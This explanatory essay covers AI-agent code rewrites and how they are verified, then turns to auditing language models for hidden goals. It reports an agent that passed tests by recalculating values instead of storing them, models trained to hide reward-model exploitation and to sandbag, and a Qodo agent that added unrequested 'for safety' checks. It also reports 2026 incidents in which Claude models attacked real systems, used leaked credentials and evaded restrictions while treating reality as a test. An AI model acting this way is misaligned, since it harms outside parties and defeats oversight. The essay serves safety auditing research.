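The command `add` puts a file on a list and returns its position. The rest of the line checks that this is the expected position. Programmers use such checks to catch mistakes during development, when they run a *debug build* of the program. Users get a *release build*, which leaves out some checks so that it runs faster.

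In Zig, the program works out what is inside the brackets in every build, so `add` always runs. Rust's `debug_assert!` removes the entire line from the release build, including `add`. Suppose the list starts empty and the file should be at position 0. In the debug build, `add` puts it there and the check passes. In the release build, the list stays empty, and a later part of the program looks for a file that isn't there. The repair is to separate the action from the check:

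```
position = add(file)
debug_assert!(position == expected)
```

In Bun, the missing file could break the feature that updates a web page while a programmer edits it. This happened only in certain projects using React, a library for building web pages, and debug builds worked. Neither the test suite's assertions nor the reviewing agents had caught it.

Once someone had reported the fault, though, the Bun team could find the line and correct it without giving up the rest of the port. Ordinary code can be corrected this way even when a trained model wrote it. OpenAI could not do the same with GPT-4o's flattery.

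After the port, Anthropic's security tool reviewed the code 11 times, and automatic tests ran the parts of Bun that read files on unusual inputs about 100 billion times. These tests led to around 15 fixes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

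### An old program as the specification

Bun's agents had a finished program to copy. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program serves as a specification, although agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. With a new program, people still have to decide how it should work, often by trying it. The C compiler falls between these two cases because its agents chose much of the design, but people had already defined the C language, and GCC could serve as a reference for how a correctly compiled program behaves.

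A good test suite is just as important as the old program. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks others can repeat the port if they have extremely thorough tests, a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, and money for the fees. Many owners of old software don't have all three. Microsoft has advertised a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", which *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls dangerously naive. The Bun port went faster than that, but this doesn't show that a bank with a 30-year-old system and few tests could do the same.

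Anthropic learned that a weak test suite can be misleading when it moved its Messages API, which customers' programs use to reach Claude, from Python to Rust. According to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week. Showing that this version behaved like the old one was much harder, because users of a live system often rely on quirks that no test covers.

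Smith (2026), in *Developer Weekly Briefing*, reports that in April the Rust version passed 98% of its tests but matched the old version on only about a quarter of real inputs. The roughly 700 tests carried over assumptions from the Python version, and more than 100 assertions were too weak. Testing every case was also impossible, since 20 yes-or-no settings alone have more than a million combinations.

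Anthropic therefore sent real requests through both versions and compared the results. Claude answered each request once, and the Rust version received a recording of the answer, so any differences had to come from the software around the model. Agents grouped the differences by likely cause and proposed corrections, and engineers reviewed every correction. By August the two versions matched on 99.6% of inputs, which still left 4,000 mismatches per million. Anthropic moved its traffic to the new version in September without an outage.

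The code took a week to write and months to check. The checking used the old program as its oracle, as Carlini had used GCC, so a company with a completely new product could not have checked its code this way.

### Does code from agents get more expensive with size?

GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime was similar in size to Bun's. The runtime manages the sessions, tools and model calls of GitHub's coding agent. Engineer's Codex reports that engineer Stephen Toub led most of the work, with a team supporting him. The port took about three and a half months and required roughly three weeks of Toub's own time and $120,000 in fees. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

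Unlike Sumner, who translated everything at once to avoid writing temporary code, GitHub replaced one component at a time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 separate sets of changes, made while GitHub kept releasing new versions.

| Project | New code | AI fees | Fees per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | $20,000 | 20 cents |
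| Bun | 780,000 lines | $165,000 | 21 cents |
| Copilot runtime | 800,000 lines | $120,000 | 15 cents |

Fees per line don't rise with project size here, but three projects with different tasks, tools and prices aren't enough to establish a trend. The table also leaves out people's time, the source of the extra cost in COCOMO.

The two larger programs were also ports, so their designs already existed and an agent could translate most files without reconsidering how the whole program fitted together. The compiler's agents had to work out the design as they went, and they got stuck at an eighth of the size. Interaction between parts therefore seems to matter more than the number of lines, as it did for human programmers.

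Agents have coordination problems too. On the first full run of the Bun port, the agents were working in the same files when one put unfinished work aside, another brought it back, and another discarded changes. Sumner had to ban the commands they used to do this and split the agents among four copies of the program.

There is less evidence on how well agents' code lasts. *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, a 2026 study described in The Next Web's *Complexity is the ceiling*, examined more than 300,000 AI-written changes in over 6,000 public projects. More than 15% of the changes added at least one problem that an automatic checker could detect. Nearly nine in ten of these problems were *code smells*, meaning code that works but is awkward to understand or change. People write such code too, so these figures alone don't show that agents are worse. They also describe changes one at a time, so they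 don't show how much harder a program becomes to change after hundreds of them.

Managers of human teams tend to put off the work that keeps a program orderly, but Carlini could assign it to agents. One merged duplicate code, which language models often produce, and another criticised the design and restructured it. This was not enough by itself to keep the compiler from reaching its limit. The Bun team expects its new code to be about as easy to maintain as the old, since it has the same structure, but the team had only two months' experience with it when Sumner wrote.

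### Human review as the bottleneck

Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that nobody read all of the new Copilot runtime. At 1,000 lines a day, one person would need 800 working days to read it. GitHub's 128 sets of changes averaged more than 6,000 lines each, so each one would take a careful reader about a week on average.

Sumner also read only part of a change of about a million lines, comparing many passages with the Zig originals and checking that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. When something went wrong, Sumner corrected the process by changing the agents' instructions so that the same mistake would not recur elsewhere.

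More reviewing agents can find more ordinary bugs, but they may miss the same things as the agent that wrote the code, and they can't tell whether the requirements are right. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that was meant to store values and return them on request. An agent made it six times faster, and it passed every correctness test. The agent had noticed that the test values followed a predictable pattern, so the new version recalculated them on request and never stored them.

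The written requirements didn't say that a storage program must store what its users give it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought of this. A second reviewer with the same requirements and tests would have had no formal reason to object. A proof would have covered only the written requirements, as with the xv6 theorem that assumed a fresh disk.

Krentsel and colleagues distinguish this *requirement gap*, between what people want and what they wrote down, from a *model gap* between the test conditions and the real world. The storage program had both, because real users' values are unpredictable. People can close both gaps completely for a small enough task, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where the requirement fits on one line and there are only 65,536 possible inputs. Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgement and realistic testing to become the main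 bottlenecks for programs in a changing world as writing code gets cheaper.

Reviewers can also miss faults that no single change contains. Smith describes a feature that an agent built at the software company Qodo over several sets of changes, each of which passed review. The finished feature differed from the plan in two ways, one of which was a second round of checking that the agent had added "for safety". This doubled the computing needed for those checks, but the code was correct, so no reviewer had a reason to reject it.

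Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, found the compiler exciting but was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never checked themselves. When tests pass, it is easy to assume that the job is done.

### Brooks's tenfold claim today

Brooks's forecast that no single invention would bring a tenfold improvement covered only the decade after 1986, but his reasoning has no expiry date.

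The Bun port took less than a tenth of the labour a human team would need. Three engineers would put in about 780 days in a working year, about 70 times the 11 days Sumner spent, though this leaves out the later repairs and security reviews. The gain in money is much smaller. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, a figure chosen for illustration, the human team would cost $600,000, about three and a half times the roughly $173,000 for the fees and Sumner's 11 days.

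For the Copilot runtime, the gain depends on how much time colleagues at GitHub spent reviewing the new code and connecting it to other programs. If the alternative was five people working for a year, or about 230 working weeks, counting only Toub's three weeks gives a 77-fold gain. Another 20 weeks of colleagues' time would reduce it to tenfold.

A defender of Brooks can accept all of this, because moving a program from one language to another is almost entirely accidental work. The original developers had already decided what the program should do. If accidental work is about half of all software development, making it 100 times faster would only roughly double overall productivity.

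The Next Web argues that writing code was never the expensive part, and that a system's complexity limits how much of it people can hand to a machine. It recommends dividing programs into parts with simple interfaces, letting agents write the parts, and checking mainly the interfaces and anything risky. It also cites a trial by the research group METR in which AI tools slowed 16 experienced programmers by nearly a fifth on projects they knew well. That trial used tools from early 2025, before any of the models described here, so it is weak evidence about current tools.

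The compiler is harder for Brooks's defenders to explain, because the agents did some of the work that Brooks considered essential. Carlini specified some features of the design and left the details to them. They were helped by decades of published work on compilers, and may do less well with problems that nobody has solved before. *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding*, on sicpers.info, describes a smaller gain in essential work. It argues that deciding what a program should do remains as complex as ever, but that people can find out sooner that they have asked for the wrong thing, because they can try a version within minutes.

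The ports also support Luu's objection that Brooks's estimate leaves out tasks that nobody attempts. Sumner's realistic alternative to a rewrite was to keep fixing memory bugs one by one. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) likewise describes a rewrite of that size as impractical before agents.

Agents have therefore cut labour at least tenfold for at least one kind of large project, where an old program and good tests define success. These projects don't show a tenfold gain for software as a whole. Brooks's view that the hard part is "deciding what to say" has held up better than his low expectations of AI, since much of the human effort went into defining what the agents should produce and checking their work.

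### Checking as an input to building

Karpathy argued in a November 2025 post, which Willison reposted, that AI learns best what a computer can check. This helps explain why models became so good at this kind of work. He wrote that to practise a task, a model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one.

Programming fits these conditions well. A model writes a function, a computer runs the tests, and training adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. The tests serve the same purpose as the labels used to train the spam filter. Verification is then part of the work of building a model, as well as work that comes afterwards. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Gergely quotes, found Fable best at hard, focused tasks with "clear reward functions".

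The same applies when people use a finished model without further training. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes how Anthropic's engineers had Claude build speed measurements for the claude.ai website and then improve the results. On three-quarters of visits, users could start typing within 0.55 seconds, down from 3.1. Timing the website shows whether a change made it faster, but not whether the change made it more pleasant.

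When tests are weak, the share of accepted programs that are wrong grows as tasks get harder. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at an easy task and gets 500 right, the tests accept those 500 and 25 wrong ones, so about 5% of the accepted programs are wrong. If it gets only 10 right on a hard task, the tests accept those 10 and about 50 wrong ones, so about 83% are wrong. A developer who rewarded all of these programs would mostly be training the model to get past the tests. This is one reason Carlini wanted the tests to be nearly perfect.

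Developers also can't train a model on a set of tests and then treat a good score on them as independent evidence, because the model may have learned the peculiarities of those tests. Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping some inputs back for the final check. This is easy for a compiler, since anyone can write a new C program and compare the result with GCC's, but developers have no comparable reference for judging whether a model is hiding something from them.

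## Auditing language models with planted hidden goals

Even without a reference for honest behaviour, people who did not build a model can *audit* it, which means investigating whether it is fit for use. To measure how good auditors are, researchers deliberately train a fault into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

### A model trained to please its graders

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It concerned the *reward model*, a second network that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot may learn to exploit those mistakes instead of helping people.

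Marks's team invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. The team trained a language model on made-up documents that described the mistakes, then trained it to exploit most of them in its answers. The model began to exploit the others too, although they had appeared only in the documents. It had therefore learned to do whatever reward models supposedly like, which is more general than a list of habits. Finally, the team trained it not to admit this when asked.

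Four other teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that received its weights and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send the model text and read its answers, and it did not find the goal.

Between them, the winning teams split the model's internal activity into features, searched the training data for suspicious documents, and had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model was more likely to reveal its hidden goal when writing as the user than in its own answers.

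Someone who sees only the model's answers may notice chocolate in an odd recipe, but that could have many explanations. A training document about reward models connects the chocolate with dozens of other habits. This difference probably explains much of the fourth team's failure. But only one team was in that position, so the experiment can't separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, or show whether the weights or the data helped more.

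### AI agents as auditors

People can't play the same auditing game twice because they already know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers gave the chocolate model to an agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

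Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test with 14 planted behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made 56 models by planting each behaviour in four ways, using either example conversations or documents about the behaviour, followed by one of two kinds of training against confessing. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

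| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

Extra tools could make the agent worse. When it had the records of test conversations, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions of its own and often pursued ideas from the records that led nowhere. The honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have.

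Success rates also differ widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. If every audit had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five audits would find the behaviour 89% of the time (1 − 0.645⁵). But with chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts and one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that second rate, five audits would find the bias about 28% of the time, so repeated audits can still miss behaviours that the auditor is bad at finding.

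### Accusing innocent models

AuditBench and the March 2025 game included no innocent models, so an auditor could suspect every model without penalty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added some. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without the right safeguards. One team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The three innocent ones had harmless oddities, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious.

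The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging, so they judged only one of the five correctly. They would have judged three correctly by flagging none. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but their total rose to only two correct.

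Training on a single correct example did restore the full ability of both sandbagging models. Training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so the auditors couldn't rely on improvement as a sign of sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

False alarms matter more when hidden goals are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and an auditor flags 58% of those but also 10% of the models without one. The auditor will flag about 12 models correctly and 98 wrongly, so about nine in ten flags will be wrong. The 58% is AuditBench's best result, and the other assumptions are invented. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and a handful of models can't establish a real false-alarm rate.

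### From planted faults to unplanned ones

Software engineers sometimes plant bugs in a program to measure how well their testers find bugs. If the testers find 10 of 20 planted bugs and 7 real ones, the engineers can estimate that the testers have found half the real bugs and that about 7 remain. The estimate is good only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones.

Nobody knows whether this holds for language models. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the planting method that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest. If auditors found 10 unplanned behaviours in a model, the estimated total would be about 20 at the first rate and 45 at the second.

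Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be too easy to audit, because narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal state, while unplanned faults may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues suggest theirs may be too hard to audit, because they trained the sandbagging in directly, whereas a model that developed the behaviour by accident might reveal it in its written reasoning.

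A planted goal is most useful for exposing weak auditing methods. If auditors know that a model has a hidden goal and still can't find it, their failure to find anything wrong with an ordinary model is poor evidence that it is safe. Finding the planted goal is less informative, because researchers can plant only the faults they have thought of.

### What testing missed in 2026

The most serious faults that Anthropic reported in Claude in 2026 involved attacks on outside systems during testing, not hidden goals. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), this led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three incidents. Claude had been practising break-ins on what its instructions described as a simulated network with no internet access, but a configuration mistake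 had left the internet connected, and Claude attacked real systems.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The audits had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no permitted solution.

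Anthropic's search had also missed some runs. In August, while collecting records for METR, an outside research group, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million records, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned task or trying to evade oversight. The models did harm to finish the task, and in the worst case they kept explaining away signs that their targets were real. Even a perfect search for hidden goals might therefore have found nothing.

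In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe incidents in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data or on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

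One of the forms was for police tips. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

An outside tester, the UK's AISI, found problems in a much smaller sample. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a security test in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. That rate is far higher than three incidents in 141,006 runs, but the two figures come from different tests and different kinds of search, so they don't measure the same thing. A failure rate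 means little without the conditions in which it was measured.

### How much access to the inside helps

Dijkstra argued that someone who can see how a program works can draw conclusions about cases that nobody has tested. The March 2025 game suggests the same is true of trained models, since the only team without access to the model's internals lost.

AuditBench reports more mixed results. For the model with a bias against AI regulation, a tool that labels internal features raised the agent's success from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16. The text-continuation tool, which doesn't read the model's internal state, raised it to 15 in 16. On the models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse on average with tools that worked on the internal state than with chat alone.

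However, the best tools required control over the format of the text that reaches the model, for example to make it continue a document instead of answering a question. The makers of public chatbots usually don't allow this. An outside auditor may therefore gain a lot from deeper access even without examining the weights.

The lesson from software engineering applies to models only to the extent that tools can read them. A programmer can read source code directly, but an auditor has to interpret features or other summaries, which can be wrong. When Anthropic used such tools to study the Mythos 5 incident, the tools gave weak evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. The researchers trusted what the model wrote more than this evidence, although they knew that it doesn't always write down everything that affects its actions.

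### Evidence from the training process

Aviation authorities examine how developers built a system as well as the finished product. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for giving up when a task was impossible within the rules, and one without. Examining how the model was built showed that Anthropic had released the version without them, which testing alone had not made clear. That version did slightly worse on tests of its conduct, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose it because employees found it more usable.

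After the incidents, Anthropic trained a copy of the model saved halfway through training on a wider set of these exercises. It then graded how badly the new version and the released one explained away inconvenient evidence, from 1 (best) to 10. The new version averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1. Anthropic now believes leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

An outsider who saw only the released model would not have known there was another version to compare it with. Training records can therefore help an auditor decide what to investigate, but they don't provide the traceability that aviation engineers expect. Anthropic had all its own records and still could not identify a single root cause. To test a suspected cause, it had to retrain the model, and few outside auditors have the computing power or permission to do that.

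### When independent checkers make the same mistakes

Auditors could also ask several AI systems to check a model, hoping that they won't all miss the same fault. Software engineers had the same hope for *N-version programming*, in which separately written versions of a program vote on the answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project. They then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

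Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often.

Some pairs were much worse. Version 3 failed 2,297 times and version 25 failed 97 times. By chance, they should have failed together on

(2,297 × 97) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.2

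inputs, so probably on none. They failed together on 94, even though their authors were at different universities. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Several programmers, for instance, had to check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. The answer is yes if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The specification was not to blame.

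A majority vote among all 27 versions would still have been right every time, because at most eight versions failed on any one input. But few projects can pay for 27 versions. In a group of three made up of versions 3 and 25 and one flawless program, the two faulty versions could have outvoted the flawless one on up to 94 inputs, which is hardly better than using version 25 alone.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little work experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

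*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models, too, often give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. In one set of questions, two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of those they both missed.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors make majority voting less accurate. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right on 99.6%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

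A model's confidence may not help to identify an error that other models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both gave consistently, though it sampled only 46 questions. These studies all measured answers to exam-like questions. Nobody has shown that AI auditors overlap as much in the hidden goals they miss, but a company shouldn't assume that they don't.

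Anthropic tested a monitor, based on another Claude model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 also did better with less context. When shown one piece of evidence at a time, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. A checker may therefore gain more independence from seeing different information than from having a different maker. Knight and Leveson's students came from two universities but all had the same geometry problem to solve.

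### When a model recognises the test

Test results are also reliable only if a system behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that hand-written software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only then. Engineers had deliberately written code to do this, so other people could find and read it.

A trained model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-search test and obtained the test's answers. In those cases the score did not measure how well the model could search. More tests of the same kind would not correct this, because the rule of three and similar calculations are valid only if future use resembles the trials.

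In the break-ins, a model made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. That mistake is hard to test for. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Of the newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Whenever the newer models did harm, they had correctly written that the environment was simulated. The result shows that they will take such actions when they treat a situation as unreal, which is dangerous if they sometimes misjudge it. It can't show how often they would harm real people.

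Monitoring a model in real use avoids part of the problem, because a monitor has to detect only what the model does, not why. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. But such a system works only where somebody has installed it, and the January incident took place in a test environment built by another company.

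### What outside auditors are allowed to see

Much of outsiders' access depends on agreements with the developer. For its investigation of the 2026 break-ins, METR received records from outside the period of the incidents and could interview employees, who had permission to share confidential information. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. Anthropic found the January incident while preparing the records, before METR had finished any of its work.

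METR had also reviewed an earlier assessment of whether Anthropic's models might act against people's interests. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the models contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report, so readers could compare the company's argument with an outsider's opinion. Such reviews are voluntary, however, and the developer can decide what to show.

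The law gives regulators more power than it gives independent auditors. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but doesn't give universities or customers the same right. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to involve any.

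An expert can learn less from the source code of a trained model than from that of an ordinary program, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights and data. An expert who could read the code but not run experiments on the model would be in a worse position to audit it than the winning teams in the March 2025 game. Access to the training records would also help, as the two versions of Mythos 5 show.

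### Whether testing behaviour is enough

Some of the evidence supports judging a model by its behaviour alone. Users care about what a model does, and AuditBench's agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion just by chatting. Its best tools also worked through text. An auditor with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on more varied conversations before trying to interpret the weights.

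Behavioural tests are much weaker evidence that a fault is absent than that one is present. Butler and Finelli made this point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* about life-critical software, where failures must be extremely rare. A trained model might also recognise the test. And an auditor who sees only outputs can't distinguish two models that differ only on untested inputs.

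Looking inside a model may not be enough either. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped little on AuditBench's hardest models, and Anthropic had complete access to Mythos 5 but discovered its recklessness only after it had attacked real systems. Behavioural tests may be enough for a fault that appears often and causes little harm. For rare and serious harm, auditors can find reasons not to release a model, but they can't yet justify strong confidence that it is safe.
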